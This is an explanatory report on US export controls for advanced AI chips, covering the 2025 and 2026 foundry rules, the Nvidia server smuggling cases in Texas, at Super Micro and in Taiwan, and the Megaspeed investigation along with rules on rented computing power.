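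### The January 2025 foundry rule

Foundries and packagers had to comply with the new rule from 31 January 2025. It covers logic chips made on a 16/14-nanometre or smaller process, or with non-planar transistors. When a foundry or packager ships one, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and that its designer intends it for data centres, and the customer's word alone is no longer enough to overcome that presumption.

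The presumption generally does not apply once someone has built the chip into a computer. It is aimed at shipments from a foundry to a designer or packager, the stage at which Sophgo's dies left TSMC. A foundry or packager can overcome the presumption in three ways.

BIS keeps a list of approved chip designers that several government departments have vetted. It began with 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and Taiwan's MediaTek. A designer that isn't on the list can also count as authorised if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in groups A:1 or A:5, which consist mostly of American allies. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent may be located in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and the designer must agree to give the foundry information for BIS.

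If the foundry packages the chip itself, at a site outside Macau and the embargoed countries, it can attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The preamble gives no separate figure for 2028.

An approved packaging company (OSAT) can make the same attestation, with the same limits. BIS initially approved 24 companies, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC itself.

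The transistor count is an estimate, made in the usual way by multiplying each relevant die's area by the transistor density of the process and adding up the results for the package. This tends to overstate the true count, because real designs rarely use the maximum density. But it doesn't require seeing a confidential design, and it leaves less room for argument. A die the size of the 910B's comes to about 61 billion transistors by this method, more than twice the limit.

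A foundry that makes restricted or presumed restricted chips for an authorised designer must report to BIS every quarter. The report identifies the designer and gives the products and quantities sold. It also includes a questionnaire about the designer's legitimacy, any matches on government blacklists and the other parties to the deal. One question is whether anyone appears to be overpaying. Any "yes" that the foundry cannot explain counts as a red flag. The foundry does not have to file these reports for designers on the approved list.

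The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant chip designers' authorised status to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would have had to apply for approval to keep it, and could then have kept it for no more than 180 days. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026, partly because the bureau needed more time to process applications.

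### One order under the rule

Suppose a new Malaysian company asks a foundry in Taiwan to make a 7-nanometre die of 275 square millimetres and says the chip is for analysing video. The foundry has never heard of the company. Under the January 2025 rule, the foundry would take these steps.

1. The process is below 16 nanometres, so the foundry presumes that the chip is a restricted data centre chip.
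2. The designer is not on the approved list. Malaysia is in neither A:1 nor A:5, so the designer cannot be authorised either.
3. The foundry multiplies 275 square millimetres by 91 million transistors and gets about 25 billion, which is under the limit.
4. The designer wants an approved packager in Taiwan to put one die in each package. The packager confirms the count, the presumption falls away and the foundry can ship without a licence, provided it has found no red flags.
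5. If the designer asks for two dies per package, the count is 50 billion and the presumption stands. It also stands if the designer chooses a packager that BIS has not approved, even with a single die, because nobody whom BIS trusts has confirmed what the finished product contains.

The packager's part closes a loophole, since a foundry that ships bare dies cannot tell whether a customer will combine them. But even an honest attestation in step 4 would not prove that the chip is harmless. If an A100 were cut into three equal parts, each would have an area of about 275 square millimetres, a TPP of 1,664 and a performance density of 6.04. The TPP and performance density are both just above the limits in 3A090.a.2, yet each part would have only about 18 billion real transistors, or 25 billion by the rule's method.

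Such a chip would still be restricted, because an attestation removes the presumption but leaves the performance limits in place. But the foundry would again be relying on the customer's description. BIS thought it "very unlikely" that a product under the transistor limit would be an advanced AI chip. That may well be true of designs made for the open market, but someone designing a chip to pass the test would try to make an advanced AI chip that stays under the limit.

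### What changed in November 2026

The November 2026 rule removes both transistor-count routes for some designers. According to National Law Review (2026), a designer loses them if either it or its ultimate parent's headquarters is in a country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in one of the five newly restricted countries, such as Malaysia. Groups D:1 and D:4 list countries that raise national security or missile technology concerns. Foundries have to check location and parent separately, because a designer in Germany with a Chinese parent loses both routes, as does a designer in Malaysia with a German parent.

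*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the scheme BIS wanted to stop. Chinese investors would set up a company in Southeast Asia, divide a design into chips that stay below the transistor limit, and order them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry. The Malaysian company in the example could be such a front. Its 25-billion-transistor chip now counts as a restricted data centre chip, whatever the packager says, unless BIS approves the designer.

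The rule also requires a licence, regardless of destination, for advanced-node chips under 3A090.a if their designer is neither approved nor authorised. This includes chips that a foundry must presume fall under 3A090.a. Without this requirement, the presumption would only classify a chip, and the need for a licence would depend on where the chip was going. When BIS wrote the presumption, it expected the AI Diffusion Rule, issued the same week, to require licences for such chips worldwide, but in May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce that rule. For the next year and a half, until the new requirement, a foundry that could not rebut the presumption could argue that it needed no licence to send the dies to a packager in a place such as Taiwan.

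The rule can also affect designers in friendly countries. Holland & Knight point out that Israel is in neither A:1 nor A:5, so an Israeli designer of advanced chips cannot be authorised and faces immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved it. A designer of smaller chips is affected only if it also can no longer use the transistor-count routes. Israel is in both D:4 and A:6, and earlier chip rules exempted D:4 countries that were also in A:6. Without a similar exception here, even a modest Israeli chip would need an approved designer or a licence. For example, the Israeli company Hailo sells a processor for cameras and cars that performs 26 trillion operations a second. At 8 bits, that is a TPP of about 208, roughly an eighth of the lowest limit in 3A090.

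TSMC reacted within days. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the company would halt some orders at 16 nanometres and below unless customers obtained American licences. Chinese designers would mostly have to use 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC said only that it knew of the rules and would comply where they applied.

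Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, citing Nikkei Asia, says that TSMC also paused shipments to designers outside China while it checked their status. A source told Nikkei that the delays would hit many young companies in Asia and affect chips for phones and self-driving cars. The article treats the presumption for 16-nanometre chips as new, but it dates from January 2025. The recent change is that many designers can no longer avoid the presumption by showing that their chip is small. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) adds that TSMC has not confirmed the pause and that nobody has said how many shipments it affected.

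### Small designers and the gap in the rules

The companies on the approved list are mostly large and well known. 이 writes that the transistor-count routes mainly served small and medium-sized designers without approved status, so the November change removes the route that small companies used most.

Moving from authorised status to approval is harder for a new company than for an old one. The factors that BIS and the other departments considered for the first list included a long history of buying advanced chips, which a start-up cannot have. A company with credible plans may still apply, but its authorised status lasts only 180 days from the day it applies, and it loses that status if the departments take longer to decide. BIS has already postponed the scheme once because it was short of time.

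BIS's estimates of the burden look low. It expected the January 2025 rule to lead to 375 more licence applications a year, at about half an hour each, or less than 200 hours for the entire industry. For the 2026 extension it estimated 20 more approved designers and 385 hours of extra work, or about 19 hours each. These figures cover only the paperwork and leave out the effects of delay, such as a start-up that could lose a customer or run out of money while its first product waits six months for a decision.

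Most small designers in allied countries will notice little change, at least if their chips are small. A German or Korean company can still have an approved packager attest to the transistor count, and the limit of 30 billion is generous for consumer products. Apple's A17 Pro, a phone processor from 2023, has 19 billion. Chinese designers lose much more. In 2025 the phone maker Xiaomi introduced its own processor, which also has 19 billion transistors and is made on a 3-nanometre process that only foundries outside China could offer. A chip like that could qualify for the transistor-count routes until November 2026, but now it needs a licence.

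Whether this is worth the burden depends on which gap one wants to close. Sophgo's order did not use the routes that BIS has just removed, because its dies were too big and, as a Chinese company, Sophgo could be neither approved nor authorised. The January 2025 rule would have stopped the order at the first attempt. The performance limits should already have stopped shipments after November 2023, if anyone had applied them to the design. The case for a presumption is therefore very strong for large dies. It burdens few designers, and one failure gave Huawei at least 2 million dies.

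The evidence is thinner for small chips. BIS reports persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies, and the A100 cut into thirds shows that a restricted chip can pass the transistor test. But no public case yet shows a front company doing this with small dies, and the rule also covers phone and camera chips that nobody would use to train a large model. BIS could have kept the routes open for small chips without HBM, or asked an approved packager to measure performance as well as count transistors. Either change would have spared many harmless products, though the second would take up packagers' time and expose confidential designs. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so companies can still propose such changes.

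A front company in an allied country is harder to deal with. Until the end of 2026, a designer with its headquarters in Germany or Japan can be authorised based on its address, its declared parent and a questionnaire that the foundry submits. If someone in Shenzhen secretly controls the designer, this will appear on the form only if the designer admits it or the foundry finds out. Under the approval process, officials with access to intelligence and licensing records will review such a company. They are better able than TSMC to spot a hidden owner, which is the best argument for making designers apply, provided the departments have enough staff to answer them in time.

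## Nvidia servers diverted through resellers

The seller of an AI server usually knows much more about its buyer than a foundry knows about the user of a bare die. But prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan say that smugglers have obtained Nvidia's servers by giving sellers false information about who would use them or where. Two men and a company have pleaded guilty in the American cases below. Other defendants deny the charges or have not yet faced trial.

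### Why Nvidia may never meet the buyer

Nvidia sells most of its data centre chips to companies such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo, which build them into servers. These companies add ordinary processors, memory, drives, power supplies and cooling in many combinations, and employ the salespeople and technicians who deal with buyers. Nvidia therefore doesn't have to negotiate with thousands of data centres, but it often invoices a server maker rather than the data centre that will use the chips.

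Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that the supply chain was "very complicated", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. He said the chips reached China "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

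This explanation fits some sales better than others. In the Texas case, the smuggler was Lenovo's customer, not Nvidia's. In the Taiwan case, Nvidia had to approve the buyer before Super Micro could sell the servers.

### The Texas network

In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million of the chips reached China, according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*.

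The Wire China, which examined the court papers, identifies the seller as Lenovo, a computer company with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. Hsu bought baseboards, which are circuit boards that connect up to eight chips, rather than complete servers. His first order, in October 2024, was 60 boards of H100s for $10.8 million. At eight chips per board, that is 480 chips at $22,500 each. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier took the boards from North Carolina through New York and Singapore to Hong Kong.

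The next buyer was Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong. It paid Hao Global $1.5 million in January 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 boards. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the user. On paper, one person owns all of Fortune Global, so a search of its shareholders would have found nothing suspicious. The Wire China linked it to Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen, through a website registration and a supplier's regulatory filings.

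BIS agents stopped the first part of the Thai order in Atlanta in February 2025. Hsu then turned to warehouses around New York, where, prosecutors allege, workers disguised the chips before export. It is unclear whether Lenovo knew that BIS had detained the Atlanta shipment. If it did, it had a strong reason to question any further delivery to Hsu.

In May 2025 investigators received a tip about pallets of Nvidia chips in New Jersey warehouses. BIS sent an undercover agent and removed the chips. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them and paid the agent a $1 million ransom. Agents detained the chips again when trucks came to collect them.

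Hsu faces up to ten years in prison, and the court scheduled his sentencing for February 2026. The local US attorney called Hsu's conviction the first in an AI diversion case, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Prosecutors have also charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, with conspiring to smuggle, and Benlin Yuan, who heads the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, with conspiring to break export law. Prosecutors allege that Gong organised the relabelling and that Yuan recruited people to inspect the chips for the Hong Kong company. Both men have pleaded not guilty. In June 2026 a Houston judge delayed what appears to be their trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

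The judge demanded records of the White House's decision to allow some sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China, but then withdrew the demand. President Trump had announced the policy change for the H200 chip on the same day prosecutors announced the Texas case. The new policy does not make the earlier shipments lawful.

Nothing in the court papers indicates that Lenovo took part. Lenovo told The Wire China that this was a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity, his papers and his assurances about export rules. That explanation is stronger for the first order than for the second, because by the second order Hsu had named a user in Thailand and Lenovo knew the boards were supposed to leave the country.

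### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men connected with Super Micro, a California server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed sales in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. Super Micro is not a defendant, as it noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

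According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the men directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan before they went to the Southeast Asian company. That company and a logistics firm allegedly repacked them for China. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* places the company in Thailand and names the Chinese internet company Alibaba as the recipient, which Alibaba denies.

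The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The department alleges that at least $510 million worth, about a fifth of those purchases, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. It gives no total for the two years, though some news reports treat the whole $2.5 billion as diverted. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for Southeast Asia from 15 May, which may explain the speed of the shipments.

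Super Micro's compliance team had papers showing the Southeast Asian company as the final user. In August 2025 the team audited a warehouse where the servers were supposed to be. Prosecutors say the servers were already in China and the defendants had put non-working replicas in their place. The defendants allegedly tried the same deception on an inspector from the Commerce Department. The department has not explained what first led investigators to the scheme, though it cites camera footage and encrypted messages.

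Reports conflict on Sun because he changed his plea. He and Liaw pleaded not guilty in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw pleads not guilty to Nvidia smuggling charges*. On 8 October, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The court will sentence him in September 2027. His plea does not establish the guilt of Liaw, who denies the charges and whose trial the judge set for 2 November 2026. Steven Chang is a fugitive.

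Prosecutors describe Super Micro's compliance team as a victim of deception. BIS could still treat the company more harshly in a civil case, because an employee's knowledge can count as the employer's. If the allegations are true, a Super Micro board member was among those who knew where the servers were going.

### The Taiwan case

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port in northern Taiwan, announced charges involving 130 Super Micro servers containing B300 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. They charged eight people over the exports to China and a ninth in a related case about money allegedly taken from a distributor (Taipei Times, 2026). This is why the headline of Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives eight defendants, while most other reports give nine.

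The eight include an Nvidia manager, whom the indictment identifies only by the surname Chang, and two Super Micro employees who have since left the company. The accused also include employees of two Taiwanese companies, Albatron Technology and Chief Telecom, according to AFP's *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026).

Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆* (2026) summarises the prosecutors' account. The owner and the general manager of a server trading company began planning in February 2025 and brought in people at Super Micro, a distributor and a data centre that July. They told the manufacturers that the servers would run in a rented facility in Taiwan. Super Micro delivered the machines in January and March 2026. The group allegedly sent 16 of the first 66 straight to China and the other 50 through Indonesia. It also sent eight of the remaining 64 through Japan and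 Hong Kong, bringing the total to 74.

The other 56 were supposedly going to a company in Japan. Taiwanese customs officials, who had less at stake in the sale than anyone who had approved it, noticed irregularities and stopped the servers.

Prosecutors put the two organisers' gain at about $21.2 million after subtracting the cost of the goods, or about $287,000 for each server that reached China. If each of the 74 servers cost $500,000, the gain would be more than half of their $37 million total cost. The two Super Micro employees allegedly knew where the servers were going and received bonuses of about $63,000 and $84,000 for completing the sale.

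Sending these servers to China was not a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors relied mainly on charges of forgery and breach of trust. Breach of trust is an offence against the person or company whose affairs the defendant handled, which makes Nvidia's position awkward. Nvidia representatives told Taiwanese officials that the company disagreed with the charges against its manager, according to *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Nvidia said it had investigated and found no indication that the manager knew of the diversion.

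The case is before a district court. Two defendants have confessed, but the trading company's owner is still at large. Prosecutors want the maximum sentence of five years for four defendants, including the Nvidia manager, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe* notes that Taiwan has not accused Nvidia itself of wrongdoing.

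### What sellers check

An end-use certificate is a buyer's signed statement of who will use the goods, where and for what, usually with a promise not to resell them. Screening means checking the names in a deal against government blacklists, and often looking into the buyer's owners, address and finances. After delivery, the seller or an outside auditor can inspect the site to check that the servers are there. Serial-number records link each unit to the sale in which it left the manufacturer.

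Nvidia and Super Micro used several safeguards for the Taiwanese order. Nvidia had to put the buyer on an approved list, and both companies reviewed the buyer's statements about who would use the servers and for what. The terms prohibited resale, and orders of about eight or more servers also required a site visit.

A certificate is reliable only if the person who signs it is honest. In September 2026 prosecutors charged Greg Lui, a Californian computer dealer, with smuggling more than $300 million worth of hardware to China. They allege that he gave manufacturers papers naming users in Malaysia and Singapore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Sales to those countries did not need a licence at the time, so officials had no application to review. Most such sales have needed one since November 2026, so BIS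 can now examine the buyer before shipment.

Screening customers against blacklists has a similar weakness. Hao Global wasn't on any blacklist, and apparently neither was the company that bought from Super Micro. A seller has to ask whether a customer could plausibly pay for and use what it orders. The US attorney in Texas described Hao Global as a shell with virtually no assets, yet it ordered $55.6 million worth of boards at once.

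Inspections seem more reliable, but Super Micro's audit came about three months after the period in which $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China, too late for even an honest inspector to stop them. An inspector who counts machines in storage also learns less than one who sees them running customers' work. Buyers rarely have a good reason to leave such expensive equipment in boxes for months, so a warehouse full of it should make an inspector suspicious.

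The inspector also needs to be independent of the sale. In *Supermicro co-founder charged in US$2.5 billion AI chip smuggling scheme to China*, Chen reports an allegation that the defendants coordinated with a "friendly" auditor. Prosecutors in Taiwan say that one Super Micro employee told the buyers how the review worked, and that another learned the true destination and took a share of the profits instead of reporting it. Even without a bribe, a salesperson who earns a bonus when an order goes through has a reason not to look closely.

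Serial numbers would help most after the authorities recover a chip, because the manufacturer can then look up its first buyer. Investigators could have used them to trace chips from the New Jersey warehouse back to Lenovo's customer, but Lenovo would not have learned from them in advance that its customer was lying.

Better inspections would be cheap relative to the goods. If an independent engineer charged $20,000 to visit a site twice without notice, the fee would be about 0.03 per cent of the price of 130 servers at half a million dollars each. Lennart Heim, an independent policy analyst, told The Wire China that some smuggling will always go on and that preventing all of it would not be cost-effective. He is surely right about small resales, but that is a weak excuse for skipping a proper visit on an order worth tens of millions of dollars.

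### The red flags of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, BIS published guidance listing warning signs that AI chips may be diverted. They include a customer that received no advanced chips before the October 2022 controls, a buyer with little public presence, a buyer that will not identify the final user, and a payment from a country or company not named in the end-use papers. Another is a data centre that cannot confirm it has the electricity, cooling and space to run the servers. BIS advised sellers to check who owns a new customer and to obtain a certificate stating the use and the user.

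The guidance came too late for Lenovo, which had taken Hsu's orders months earlier. The Taiwan case is a fairer test because the organisers approached Super Micro's staff about two months after BIS published it. According to the prosecutors' account, these signs were visible:

| Warning sign | Who could see it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The data centre lacked space for 130 servers | The Nvidia manager, and anyone who checked the site | Before Nvidia approved the sale |
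| The buyer lacked the money to pay | The Nvidia manager and the distributor that advanced it | Before delivery |
| The money came from a Chinese company | The Nvidia manager | During the sale |
| The servers were leaving Taiwan | Exporters and customs officials | From early 2026 |

The lack of space and the Chinese money closely match the warning signs in the guidance. If the prosecutors are right, Nvidia's own manager saw both signs and concealed the source of the money. In that case, a longer list of signs would not have helped, and someone outside the sales team needed to see the evidence too.

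Even if Nvidia's manager knew nothing of the diversion, as the company says, its review still has a problem. Prosecutors say the site was too small for the servers, which a visitor could have discovered by comparing the floor plan with the dimensions of a server. A shortage of floor space is much harder to hide with a false document than the source of a payment.

Lenovo's position is less clear. Hsu paid it through Hao Global, so it may not have seen that the money came from China. But BIS had already told sellers, in its older guidance, to resolve doubts about a customer. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that Nvidia could do everything right and not be to blame if a company like Lenovo fails to check its own buyers.

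### Nvidia's reply

Bloomberg's November report describes a more basic disagreement about what counts as suspicious. Huang had repeatedly said that Nvidia prioritizes customers with the infrastructure to use its products immediately. Yet Nvidia had approved sales to companies that allegedly lacked space for the hardware and then diverted it. When Bloomberg asked about such sales, Nvidia replied that "a startup's growth plan in a friendly nation is an opportunity for America" and not a red flag.

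New cloud companies order servers before their buildings are ready, because chips and electricity connections take time to arrive. A rule against selling to them would favour large companies that already own data centres. But BIS's guidance requires a seller to ask a start-up more questions, not to turn it away, and an honest start-up should be able to show a lease, a power contract and a plausible source of money.

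Nvidia also told The Wire China that it sells mainly to well-known companies that help it ensure compliance, and that it provides no support or repairs for restricted products. In May 2026, days after the seizure in Taiwan, Huang called on Super Micro to strengthen its checks. Server makers have more contact with buyers, but Nvidia decides who gets its scarcest chips. It can require a site visit or a customer's financial records before supplying them, and few server makers could realistically refuse.

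### Huang's admission

For years Huang said there was no evidence of diversion. He repeated this to reporters in Taipei in May 2025, three months after BIS had stopped Hsu's shipment in Atlanta. As prosecutors brought more cases, Nvidia instead played down the scale of the trade. After its manager's arrest in July 2026, a spokesperson called smuggling a "nonstarter", according to The Business Times. The company argued that nobody could sensibly build a data centre from smuggled parts without its support. The organisers' alleged profit in Taiwan suggests that some Chinese buyers disagreed and were willing to pay far more than the normal price.

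On 3 December 2026 Huang told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said he first suspected diversion "around 2025", according to International Business Times UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export law, and said it had no proof against Megaspeed, a Singaporean data centre company under investigation.

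*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren accusing Huang of lying. She said he had denied there was any evidence of smuggling when it was already front-page news in the New York Times. Whether he lied depends on what he knew and believed at the time, which the hearing did not settle. But he kept saying there was "no evidence" after journalists had published some, and that was a much stronger claim than "we have not confirmed it".

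The admission doesn't prove a violation, because a general belief that some servers are going to China does not legally count as knowledge about a particular shipment. But the admission makes it harder for Nvidia to argue in a future case that its staff had no reason to check a buyer with no data centre more closely.

Huang promised the senators a new chief compliance officer, a board committee on export controls and tracking software, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. In a case like Taiwan's, the compliance officer's powers will matter most. An officer who can block a sale, and whose pay does not depend on it, could demand proof of space and funding directly from the buyer. But an officer who reviews only what the sales staff pass on would have the same information Nvidia's reviewers had when they approved the 130 servers.

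## Megaspeed and the November 2026 rule on rented computing power

Chinese companies can use servers smuggled into China, but they can also rent servers in Malaysia and use them over the internet. Until November 2026, many companies believed that such rentals were lawful. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, rented computing power to the Chinese internet company Alibaba. American investigators suspect that Megaspeed also diverted chips to China, which it denies. BIS announced new limits on rentals on 15 November 2026, a day before the government published details of its Megaspeed investigation.

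### From gaming company to cloud partner

Megaspeed began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company. On 10 November 2023, a British Virgin Islands entity owned by Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, sold it to a Singaporean owner. Four days later, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner, a status for companies that rent out computing power on Nvidia's equipment, according to The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified that Nvidia had first reviewed Megaspeed's engineering, financing, land, electricity and customer commitments, which came from Alibaba.

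The sale took place a week before companies with a Chinese parent began to need a licence for advanced chips even outside China. Because its new parent was Singaporean, Megaspeed did not need one, though the timing of the sale may be a coincidence.

Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to business filings cited in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). In January 2024, Megaspeed agreed to rent computing power to a unit of Alibaba. Alibaba paid in June, and Megaspeed's subsidiaries began importing Nvidia chips to Malaysia and Indonesia. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, also made a loan. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged its entire business as collateral for it, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

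By November 2025, Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg figures in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. That made Megaspeed Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

### The inspections and Nvidia's sales ban

In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia because of doubts about the size of its purchases. According to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of reporting by the New York Times, some Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes. American officials worried that Megaspeed might ship it elsewhere after the visit. They also suspected that some chips were already in China, but they had no conclusive evidence.

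In February 2025 Singapore opened its own investigation into whether Megaspeed had made false declarations when it bought servers. In May the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. On 24 June BIS agents and Singaporean officers jointly inspected the company, and Singapore seized Alice Huang's passport.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the same month. Jensen Huang testified that during a site visit Nvidia's staff got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look at some of the boxes. Nvidia also refuses to approve a server maker's sale if the server maker names a company on the list as the buyer. It got BIS's permission before replacing Megaspeed's failed parts under warranty, which was a sensible precaution because General Prohibition Ten forbids a company to service chips it knows have been diverted.

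Megaspeed kept receiving chips after the sales ban. In November 2025 its Malaysian subsidiary imported 17,544 Blackwell chips from a company that assembles hardware for Nvidia. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, testified that Nvidia might never have told its assemblers about the ban. If the assembler didn't know about it, it had no reason to check whether its customer was on the list.

Nvidia's inspections also missed part of the stock. Nvidia had told the government how many chips it saw in Megaspeed's data centres. Bloomberg compared that number with trade records and found that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more. Nvidia then went to separate warehouses and confirmed that boards with Blackwell chips were there, but it would not say how many. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they need import records to work out how many should be there.

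In October 2025 Nvidia said publicly that it had no reason to believe anyone had diverted the products, and that the US government had not asked it to restrict Megaspeed. It did not mention that it had already restricted Megaspeed.

### What is known and what is alleged

The purchases, the rental agreement with Alibaba and Nvidia's sales ban are well documented, but Megaspeed is only alleged to have sent chips to China. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, but according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), the government's joint statement of 16 November announced no charges. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the server declarations. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of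 Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024*, and they are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Jensen Huang, who admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November.

The most specific evidence of unlawful shipments comes from a data centre project in Shanghai linked to Alice Huang. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report, describes a filing in which a company called Shanghai Shuoyao offered a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as security for a loan of 96 million yuan, or about $14 million. A borrower could invent its collateral, but reporters entered the serial number from the filing in a public warranty database and found that it belonged to a rack of this type made by Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company. Sending Blackwell chips to China without a licence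 has always been illegal.

How the rack reached Shanghai is unknown, and Gigabyte would not say who first bought it. El Financiero's *Nvidia, en ‘aprietos’* (2026) reports that Shanghai Shuoyao has important ties to Megaspeed, but this does not show that Megaspeed supplied the rack. Some other servers, at a Shanghai site linked to Megaspeed, apparently came through Aperia Cloud Services, another Singaporean partner of Nvidia. *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips* (Mohan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg source who identified Aperia as their first buyer. Singapore's police announced in July 2026 that three Aperia companies would face fraud charges for allegedly telling server makers that an Aperia company would be the final user.

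On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies, including Apex and Speedmatrix, on the Entity List. BIS will review licence applications for them with a presumption of denial, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Alibaba called Apex's listing a mistake and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's processors. BIS had left out the footnote that applies the Entity List's own foreign direct product rule, and TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that another version of the rule already covers advanced chips wherever a foundry makes them. The omission therefore matters mainly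 for less powerful chips made abroad.

### Why Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

Unlike any shipment to Shanghai, Megaspeed's rental agreement with Alibaba was a kind of arrangement that Washington had long allowed. The EAR control goods, software and technology. A customer that rents computing power sends data and instructions to a server and gets results back, but the server stays where it is. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

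Someone still had to export the chips to the data centre. Since November 2023 a Chinese cloud company had needed a licence to receive advanced chips at its own site in Malaysia, but a Malaysian or Singaporean company without a Chinese parent did not need one and could then rent the chips to the Chinese company.

BIS set a limit in May 2025, when it warned suppliers that they might need a licence if foreign data centres used American chips to train models for Chinese parties. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) explains that this warning relied on older bans concerning weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. The limit therefore depended on what the supplier knew about a model's purpose, which a company selling servers would rarely learn.

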